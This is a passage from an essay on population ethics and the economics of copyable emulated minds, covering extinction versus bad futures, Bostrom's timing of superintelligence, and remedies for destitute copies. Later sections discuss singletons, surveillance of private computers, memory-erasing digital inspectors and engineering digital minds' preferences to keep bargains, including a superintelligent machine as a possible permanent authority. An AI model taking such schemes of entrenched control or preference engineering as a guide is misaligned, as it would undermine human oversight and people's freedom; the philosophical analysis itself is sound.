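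A strict asymmetry also has the alarming implication that extinction can be better than a good future. Suppose one life in a trillion goes wrong in the good future and is worth −1. That makes 10<sup>33</sup> bad lives, and if the good ones count for nothing, the whole future is worth −10<sup>33</sup>, which is much worse than extinction at −5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. A weaker asymmetry avoids this by letting good lives make up for bad ones, or by giving us some reason to create happy people and a stronger reason to avoid creating miserable ones. But on either view, the size of the future matters.

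### When the people are copies

The non-identity problem arises because a small change in timing produces a different child, and copying may remove this problem. An owner with a stored file of the lawyer could start her tomorrow in a pleasant apartment or a bare office, and it seems natural to say the same person would wake up in either. The copy in the office could then complain that she could have had the apartment. If every life in C came from a file that would otherwise have had a life at +100, each person would lose 99 units, and the person-affecting entry for C would change from 0 to −9.9 × 10<sup>46</sup>, nearly the entire value of the good future.

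This works neatly only if both futures run the same files the same number of times. If minds can live in comfort only when there are a tenth as many, nine out of ten copies in the crowded future would not have run in the comfortable one. Nothing about ten identical files determines which one would have run. Greaves discusses theories that try to minimize harm, where a person's harm is the difference between her life and the best life she could have had. Some of them need a rule for matching people in one outcome with counterparts in another, and such a rule seems to have no basis for matching identical copies. Harm-minimizing theories also have the odd result that if the lawyer's copy could have had a life at +100 but will have one at +50, it may be better not to start her at all.

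Copying also challenges the asymmetry. Eve isn't around to complain if nobody creates her, but the lawyer already exists. If Parfit was right about what matters in survival, then before the copying the lawyer can look forward to the copy's life much as she looks forward to her own. A miserable copy would then be bad for someone who already exists, a happy copy would be good for her, and if she were never copied, she could say that she had missed out on another life. People who think each copy is a new person from the start can reject this argument, and they have the simpler account of who suffers when a copy's life goes badly.

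The number of victims may also be unclear. Yudkowsky (2008) asks in *For The People Who Are Still Alive* whether a computer that runs the same emulated mind on three processors in exact synchrony contains three people or one. If identical experiences count only once, erasing a trillion copies in lockstep would destroy 50 units of welfare instead of 5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Copies of a lawyer who work for different clients would diverge within moments, so this uncertainty hardly affects an economy of working copies. It could matter a great deal to someone who wanted to spread happiness across the universe with as few resources as possible.

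Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a related worry about filling the future with copies of whichever life scores highest. Most people would prefer a world of varied lives, but on the total view a world of identical ones is at least as good. If variety matters in itself, a future filled with a few lineages of copies loses much of its value, even if every copy is happy and solvent.

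Yudkowsky also gives another reason for putting existing people first. If the universe is so large that every possible person lives somewhere, creating more people here doesn't save anyone from never existing, so we should concentrate on giving good lives to those who are already our responsibility. He admitted he was confused about the underlying theory, and commenters objected that if everything happens somewhere, it is unclear why any of our actions matter.

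### Speed, safety and the people alive now

In 2003, Bostrom asked what his astronomical waste argument would imply for someone who cares only about existing people. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He judged this loss roughly comparable to the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

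But Bostrom thought it would be unwise to put the chance that some of them would live long enough to benefit below 1 percent. The stakes could then be astronomical even on a person-affecting view. Suppose the trillion people in the table have a 1 percent chance of living to enjoy the whole good future themselves, rather than leaving it to successors. In extinction they would then lose an average of 10<sup>45</sup> units, compared with the 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> in the table. This assumes that welfare keeps rising in proportion to resources. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with much less money, but thought future technology might convert resources into longer lives and greater mental powers without such sharply diminishing returns.

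Existing people would also have a reason to hurry that doesn't apply on the total view. A delay that makes space settlement safer doesn't help people who die in the meantime, so existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age. Emulated minds wouldn't age in the same way, and those who could afford storage could wait. Those too poor to pay for it couldn't, so poverty could give them a reason to hurry, as aging does for humans.

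In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops the case for launching superintelligence soon. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, might kill everyone or cure aging. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

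Waiting makes sense if it lowers the risk fast enough. Let *p* be the initial risk, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, existing people should wait about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, they should wait about nine years. On the total view, with a billion-year future and no other dangers, the 20 percent case would justify waiting about 160 years, until another year of safety work gained less than the year itself was worth.

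An online critic pointed out that the person-affecting arithmetic in Bostrom's paper would favor killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom presents the paper as a partial analysis that leaves the impersonal perspective for future work and sets aside digital minds with moral status, including any emulated minds who matter morally.

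### Which loss should come first?

Bostrom's maxipok rule gives priority to preventing existential catastrophes. In this example, B and D are not existential catastrophes, but A, C and E are, since even C achieves only 1 percent of the good future's value. The rule fits the total view well. Compared with the good future, extinction loses 10<sup>47</sup> units, endless subsistence 9.9 × 10<sup>46</sup> and endless misery 1.01 × 10<sup>47</sup>. By this measure, misery is the worst outcome, but only about 1 percent worse than extinction. If extinction were twice as likely as endless misery and equally easy to prevent, someone who holds the total view should work on extinction first.

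Bostrom accepts that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. On the total view, extinction would be beneficial if the only alternative were endless misery. He also gives reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on adding up lives. One is that we may be confused about what is valuable, and survivors could learn more and choose better. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to humanity's shared project of building a more just society, pursuing knowledge and carrying on its traditions. Endless subsistence might betray that project too, if nobody had time for anything except work.

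People who give priority to reducing suffering object that the concept of existential risk leaves out some of the worst possible outcomes. They give the example of a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy beings and 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. Only about one being in ten billion suffers, so humanity has fulfilled nearly all its potential and no existential catastrophe has occurred. Yet there are about 100 trillion times as many unhappy beings as humans who have ever lived. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on this cosmic scale. S-risks could include the creation of a large class of enslaved or destitute copies in an otherwise flourishing civilization.

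On this view, preventing extinction keeps both very good and very bad futures possible. Suppose that survival will lead either to endless subsistence (C) or to endless misery (E). If happiness and suffering count equally, survival is worth having as long as the chance of misery is below 50 percent. If suffering counts 1.2 times as much, a life in C is worth 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 and a life in E is worth 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, so the chance of misery must be below about 27 percent. A small difference in values can therefore greatly affect whether it is better to secure the future first or improve it first. But if survival will probably lead to the good future, valued at +100, moderate suffering-focused views also favor preventing extinction.

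The argument for improving the future in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) does not depend on giving suffering special weight. It separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe that leaves the future with roughly no value, from Flourishing, the value of the future if we avoid one. MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) supposes an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving civilization that achieves 10 percent of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing a near-perfect future for survivors would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

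The contrast is even greater if survivors would live at subsistence level forever, in a future with 1 percent of its possible value. Perfecting the future would then matter 396 times as much as guaranteeing survival, and raising each life from +1 to +1.25 would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction. MacAskill adds that most people have selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes, so long-term flourishing is likely to get less attention.

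These ratios compare only the sizes of the two problems, not how much anyone can do about them. If the ratio is 36, work on flourishing does more good than work on survival only if the same effort closes more than a thirty-sixth as large a share of the flourishing gap as of the survival gap. MacAskill regards doubts about whether it would as the strongest objection, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly comparable priority. That caution seems right, because people know several ways to make extinction less likely, but nobody has shown how to influence living standards a million years from now.

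His conclusion also depends on expecting survivors to fall far short of the best future, which Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defends. If survivors would achieve 95 percent of the possible value, guaranteeing survival would add 19 percent and perfecting the future only 4 percent. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the essays' model calculates a future's value by multiplying factors between zero and one, so no future can be worse than nothing, although such futures are easy to imagine. MacAskill says that risks of vast suffering might be the top priority on some values, but that his series is mostly about making good futures better. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), a forum debate on the same choice, Peter Wildeford doubts that the two kinds of work are so distinct, since much policy work on global catastrophes covers many threats besides extinction.

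Someone unsure which theory is right might weight the value each theory assigns to an outcome by their confidence in that theory. Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* shows that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favors the recommendations of the total and critical-level views, even for someone who gives them little credence. With 1 percent confidence in the total view and 99 percent in the person-affecting view, a century's delay still counts as a loss of 10<sup>38</sup> units, vastly more than the erasure of a trillion people. This calculation assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both theories, and the resulting decision follows a view the person almost entirely rejects. Many people would distrust the method because of this result.

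The method is less decisive about subsistence because the two views it favors conflict. Someone who divided their confidence between the total view and a critical level of 10 would need more than 90 percent confidence in the total view to prefer C to extinction.

We rarely have to choose between endless subsistence and extinction, so it is more useful to compare C with the good future. The theories mostly agree on that comparison. Raising lives from +1 to +100 is a great improvement on the total, average and critical-level views, and in this example it also halves suffering. Only a person-affecting view that treats the two populations as different people is indifferent, and copying weakens its reason for indifference. All five views also rank endless misery last. So people who disagree about how bad it would be if space were never settled still have good reason to give high priority to preventing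 permanent misery and improving permanent subsistence.

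## What could prevent destitution, and what would the remedies risk?

### A guaranteed income

The most obvious remedy is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone that covers the cost of running one mind. It could work well if nobody made copies. But Bostrom argues that a program that guaranteed a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, even in a very fast-growing economy.

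Suppose a public fund earns enough each year to pay the running costs of a billion emulated minds, but only a million exist, so it has a thousand times what it needs. After ten doublings there are 1.024 billion minds, and the fund can no longer pay for them all. If the population doubles every month, that takes ten months. If the fund's income also doubles every year, it lasts less than a month longer. A fund a million times larger than needed would fall short after twenty doublings.

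If the fund that pays the guaranteed income failed, more minds could be left destitute than if it had never existed. When the income covers a mind's running cost, any wage is a gain, so copying stays profitable even after wages fall below running cost. In the earlier model of falling wages, wages equal running cost when the population has grown 10,000-fold. If the guaranteed income lets the population grow 40,000-fold, wages fall to half of running cost, and no ordinary worker can live on her wages when the fund fails.

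Biological humans would run short of money before digital minds did. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a basic income that humans share with digital minds, meaning any minds that run on computers. As copying added recipients, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs long before it fell below what a cheap digital mind needs. If the money instead went wherever it bought the most life, it might give a digital mind another year rather than a human another day. To protect humans, a government would have to restrict copying or favor humans over minds that mattered just as much and needed the money more.

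Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that copying digital minds could bankrupt a welfare system in the short run, whereas human population growth could do so only in the very long run.

### Paying the lineage

A participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggested paying a fixed income to each copy lineage and leaving it to support its own copies. A lineage of 30,000 would receive the same income and number of votes as a person who had never made a copy. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest that someone who copies herself might have to share her vote with the copies. Otherwise, whoever could afford the most copies could win elections and control welfare payments and property law.

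This rule protects the fund, because making copies no longer brings in public money, but it does much less to protect the copies. Suppose 1,000 lineages each receive enough to run 100 minds. In 990 of them, there are ten members, who each receive ten times their running cost. The other ten lineages have 1,000 members each, so each member receives only a tenth of what they need. Only 1 percent of lineages are poor, but they contain 10,000 of the 19,900 minds.

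The law would also have to define a lineage. A copy who has lived apart for a century may want an income and a vote of her own, but if leaving were easy, lineages would split to collect more payments. The participant suggested a yearly quota of new lineages, tied to economic growth. Applicants who didn't get a place could run very slowly, or wait in storage, until one opened.

Another participant asked how the law could protect members from abuse if their lineage could delete them. A lineage that may lawfully delete a copy can make her do almost anything by threatening to delete her. The first participant had proposed something like child protective services, but this would require an agency that could inspect lineages and overrule them.

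### Paying before copying

The public wouldn't have to support copies if whoever made them had to provide for them first. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would probably limit this despite their commitment to reproductive freedom, perhaps by requiring parents to get a permit or post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. They argue that if we would accept such rules for ourselves, it may be fair to apply them to digital minds who can reproduce that quickly.

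At the 5 percent return used earlier, a bond worth 20 years' running cost would pay to run a copy at human speed forever. The bond could also be as small as about a week's running cost, which would pay to store her forever if storage costs a thousandth as much as running.

Even the largest bond might not slow copying much. A copy could borrow the 20 years' running cost at 5 percent, and the yearly interest would equal one year's running cost. The bond would pay for her hardware and her wages would pay the interest, so she would still be worth making at any wage above running cost. If her wages fell, a bond that creditors can't touch would let her stop paying the lender and keep running, whereas without a bond she would lose her hardware. Lenders would expect to bear this loss and charge more, which would discourage the riskiest copies.

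Bonds also have to hold assets that earn money without the copy's labor, and an economy has a limited supply of these. Suppose bonds in the worked model can hold at most a quarter of all capital. Copying then has to stop once the population has grown 625-fold, because the income from that quarter just covers everyone's running cost. Wages at that point are still four times running cost.

A bond meant to cover a copy's running costs fails if its investments do badly or if those costs rise faster than expected. Requiring a bond also prevents some lives that would have been good, since a copy might have been glad to live on her wages alone. Enforcing the requirement means finding the copies whose makers never posted a bond.

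### Owning capital before wages fall

In 1994 Hanson advised anyone who might live to see emulation to diversify. They could buy mutual funds and real estate, trade a share of their future wages for other assets, or save more.

In the worked model, a small holding of capital is enough to prevent destitution. Suppose a worker starts with a wage of 100 and owns only a hundredth of an average person's share of capital, which earns her 1. By the time the population has grown 10,000-fold, her wage is 1 and her capital earns 100, so her income is the same as before. During the transition, though, her income falls to 20 when the population has grown 100-fold. She also has to keep her capital to herself, because at the end it could support at most her and 99 copies who never work.

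This remedy needs courts that protect property, but it doesn't need a government to forbid or inspect anything. Its main weakness is that the people in most danger own the least. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, notes that not everyone has money to invest and raises the possibility of giving each citizen an endowment at 18. This could work for a fixed group of people, but if every new copy could claim an endowment, copying would exhaust the money, just as it would with a basic income. Hanson also expected some people to ignore the advice and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

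### Taxes, minimum wages and quotas

Governments could instead try to keep wages up. In the worked model, a tax, a minimum wage and a quota can each stop copying where wages are twice running cost, but they differ in who receives the surplus. The table counts the starting population as one and measures money in units of one mind's yearly running cost.

| Rule | Minds at work | Wage | Who receives the surplus |
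|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 | Nobody, because there is none |
| Yearly tax of 1 on each mind | 2,500 | 2 | The government, which collects 2,500 |
| Minimum wage of 2 | 2,500 | 2 | Workers who have jobs |
| Quota of 2,500 permits | 2,500 | 2 | Whoever owns the permits |

The tax leaves workers as poor as before, since each earns 2, pays 1 in tax and spends 1 on her hardware. If the government returned the money equally to every mind, each new copy would get her tax back and copying would resume. Fixed payments to lineages would avoid this. Hanson preferred taxes on emulated minds and their copies to a ban, and thought the proceeds should go to those who would otherwise lose from emulation. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also thought especially heavy taxes unwise, because groups that a society sets apart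 are more likely to rebel.

A minimum wage helps only minds who have jobs. If a government introduced this one when 10,000 minds already existed, employers would keep 2,500 of them and the other 7,500 would have no wages.

All three rules would also cut the income of capital owners from 10,000 to 5,000, so the richest people in the economy would have a strong motive to oppose or evade them.

Hanson thinks employers could evade a minimum wage by enslaving emulated minds. His post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* draws on Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom, which spread in the sixteenth century when land became plentiful and workers scarce. Forcing people to work is profitable only if hiring free workers costs much more than keeping forced workers alive. If it costs $10 a year to run an emulated mind and the law sets her minimum wage at $100, an employer can gain $90 a year by secretly copying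 her and forcing the copy to work. Hanson's solution is to let wages fall until hardly anyone has a reason to do this.

Hanson's argument applies to any rule that keeps wages well above running cost, including quotas and large bonds. But low wages wouldn't completely remove the temptation to enslave workers. If threats made a slave 20 percent more productive than a free worker, an owner would still profit even when free workers earned only their running cost. Hanson's solution also leaves the poverty in place, because it discourages slavery by making free workers almost as cheap as slaves.

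### A right not to be erased

Rights could protect a mind that has run out of money. According to a passage from Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, if it would be wrong to let a biological person die in some condition, it would also be wrong to switch off an emulation in that condition. Sandberg saw that this could leave society with many emulated "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Destitute minds would raise the same problem in much larger numbers.

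A right to exist could mean several things. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg asked whether we should store such an emulation indefinitely. It also raises the question of whether emulations have a right to run in real time, so that they can take part in the society around them. BioEdge mentions a weaker right to run from time to time.

These rights have very different costs, but unrestricted copying would eventually make any of them unaffordable. A fund that could pay for full human speed until the population had doubled ten times would last for about 18 doublings if it paid for only one day of running a year. If it paid only for storage, it would last for about 20 doublings at a thousandth of the cost of running, and about 43 at a ten-billionth. At one doubling a month, even 43 doublings take less than four years. A right to storage is secure only if the law limits copying or each new copy comes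 with a small bond to pay for its storage.

The law would also need to define how much lost experience counts as erasure, because restarting from a backup causes only a partial death, as Sandberg put it in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. If the law let owners destroy up to one subjective day of experience, they could end an hour-long spur, but a creditor would have to save any copy who had lived apart from the others for ten years.

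Hanson would rather rely on contracts. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he suggests that before a mind is copied, it could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough protection, even for minds as capable as adult humans. One unusually compliant person could agree to bad terms, and her copies could then make up a whole underclass. A right that nobody can waive would protect those copies, but it would also forbid bargains that some minds sincerely want, and employers might respond by making fewer copies.

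### When one country's rules aren't enough

Suppose two countries start with equally large economies. One allows free copying and doubles its output every month, while the other restricts copying and doubles its output every two months. After a year, the first economy is 64 times larger. Shulman expects such a lead to bring military power too. The faster-growing country might disarm its rival, or the rival might abandon its restrictions to keep up.

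Bostrom makes the general point that a country can control competition within its borders, but competition between countries will then favor countries that don't. Countries that expect to be overtaken might even give up their protective rules before it happens.

The careful country needn't become poor by falling behind if its rival respects the border, but trade could still lower wages there. If clients can buy contracts over a network from lawyers in the free-copying country, wages for emulated lawyers will fall in both countries unless the careful one blocks the imports.

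Delaying emulation could make matters worse. Hanson argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only lead another country to develop the technology later. Computers would be cheaper by then, so the first few dozen people to become emulations could run very fast and copy themselves immediately. They might fill almost all the jobs in the economy before anyone else could compete. An earlier, slower transition would give more people time to take part, or at least to buy some capital.

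### A single authority

Bostrom concludes that if competition would otherwise destroy what we value, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which can prevent challenges to itself. With no outside competitors to fall behind, it could tax copying or support leisure.

A singleton could take many forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It could also leave most of life alone. It wouldn't have to ban new ways of living in advance, because it could step in later if one became dangerous.

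Bostrom doesn't claim that competition will lead to disaster. He also treats whether to promote a singleton now as a separate question, because creating one would raise the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. A singleton would have no neighbors to shelter refugees, apply pressure or show that people can live differently, as a country with a cruel government usually does.

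A singleton might also slow the settlement of space, because distant colonies could escape its control and start competing again. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. The singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it could instill this desire reliably. Even a 10,000-year delay would lose little of a billion-year future. The greater danger is that rulers who benefited from the delay would never end it.

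### Looking inside every computer

A singleton that limited copying would have to know where copies were running. Hanson thinks that hidden slavery might be very hard to detect without continually inspecting every object that could contain a computer. Police usually look for bodies, witnesses and missing persons, but an emulated slave may leave none of these, because her original is still at work and no outsider knows that the copy exists.

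Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers, because someone could create, imprison, mistreat or murder minds inside one without anybody noticing. To protect privacy, they suggest sending in a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and discards its memories of everything else. The inspector's code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked.

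This idea would prevent gossip and blackmail, but it would not protect against bad laws. A government that made criticism a crime could use the same inspector to search every private conversation for critics. Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography might make some activities easier to hide, so the inspector could also miss things.

A secret data center with a million slaves would use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so governments could find it without inspecting every household computer. Finding such data centers might be enough to keep slavery from dominating the economy, but it wouldn't protect a mind that someone was tormenting on a computer at home.

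### Copies who enforce the rules

Copying could also make rules easier to enforce. A superorganism, Shulman's term for a self-sacrificing group of copies, could limit its numbers without a law, because no member would want to make extra copies for her own benefit.

Copying emulated minds could also provide reliable officials. Testers would examine one emulated mind thoroughly, save her state and make as many copies as they needed. After a short period of work, a fresh copy from the same file would replace each official, so none would have time to become corrupt or change her mind. There could be as many officials as other residents.

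Shulman explains how rival powers could use this method to enforce a treaty, for example one that limited copying:

1. Each power contributes copies from its own trusted lineage to joint inspection teams.
2. The teams run inside a program that anyone can examine and that protects them from tampering.
3. The inspectors check both territories, and any member can raise an alarm independently.
4. They may send only short, public messages, so that they can't pass on military secrets in code.
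5. They regularly return to their saved states, which erases what they have seen.

If this worked, countries could limit copying together without fear of falling behind. With enough members, the arrangement could grow into a singleton.

Shulman acknowledges that the same abilities could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism." Ordinary tyrants depend on soldiers who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a tyrant with a million copies of one loyal soldier would only need to test beforehand whether that one would obey. Superorganisms might also have little interest in the problem the treaty was meant to solve, since their members don't mind deletion.

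Hanson doubts that this kind of cooperation would spread so far. In his reply to Shulman, he observes that evolution and human organizations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. Copies who adapt to different jobs learn different things and may come to want different things, and detecting and correcting these differences could take a lot of resources. A lineage that kept returning to one saved mind would lose much of what its members had learned. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of cooperation with fewer resources.

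This is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would take over the whole economy, but a weaker objection to the inspection teams. Inspectors do a narrow job that may change little from day to day, and the treaty requires them to forget what they learn. A few reliable lineages might be enough to police a world in which everyone else traded as Hanson expects.

### Control or competition?

Free competition might make poverty permanent. A strong authority might prevent that but become a tyranny. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and permanent tyranny is worth −20. Suppose also that free competition has a 60 percent chance of leading to endless subsistence, and that either path otherwise leads to the good future. The table shows how high the risk of tyranny can be before a strong authority becomes the worse choice.

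| Value of endless subsistence | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny |
|---|---|
| 67 (decent lives) | 17 percent |
| 1 (lives barely worth living) | 50 percent |
| −20 (bad lives) | 60 percent |

Someone who agrees with Hanson that most emulated minds would enjoy their lives should accept only a fairly small risk of tyranny to prevent their poverty, while someone who expects them to be miserable should accept a much larger risk. This comparison leaves out the possibility that a singleton would also prevent wars, which would favor control, or wrongly forbid something valuable, which would favor competition.

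Some remedies mostly avoid this choice because they don't require anyone to count copies. People who own capital before wages fall need only courts that protect it. A fixed income for each lineage requires a list of lineages and a way to stop them from splitting, but nobody gains by hiding a copy or inventing one. Both remedies depend on property and borders staying secure for a long time while other people compete freely. Both also leave out copies whose lineages are poor or don't care about them.

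Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that could make such protections easier to maintain. In their example, humans share the world with digital minds who get far more welfare from the same resources. Giving those minds 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent would be almost ideal for someone who wanted the greatest total welfare. It could also be excellent for humans, because in an economy a million times larger than today's, their share would be 100 times everything we now produce.

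The difficulty is making the majority keep the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and who design their successors to do the same. They consider the objection that it is wrong to engineer someone's preferences to secure her consent, and reply that whoever builds a mind from scratch has to give it some preferences. This reply works less well for emulations, which start with the preferences of the people whose brains they copy. For them, Shulman's advice to select and test the first emulated minds carefully seems more acceptable, because it means choosing among people who already have decent values, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses.

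Storage may be the cheapest way to preserve the option of running destitute emulations later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems whose freedom society has to restrict for safety, so that society can compensate them later. Destitute emulations could also be stored until computing is cheaper or someone finds a safe way to limit copying. For copies whose makers are willing to pay a small bond, this requires honest archives and a court that will order a restart, but no world government. It assumes that a later society will have room for the stored emulations and will want to run them again.

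None of these milder remedies would help a mind someone had copied in secret. Finding her would require the power to look inside other people's computers.
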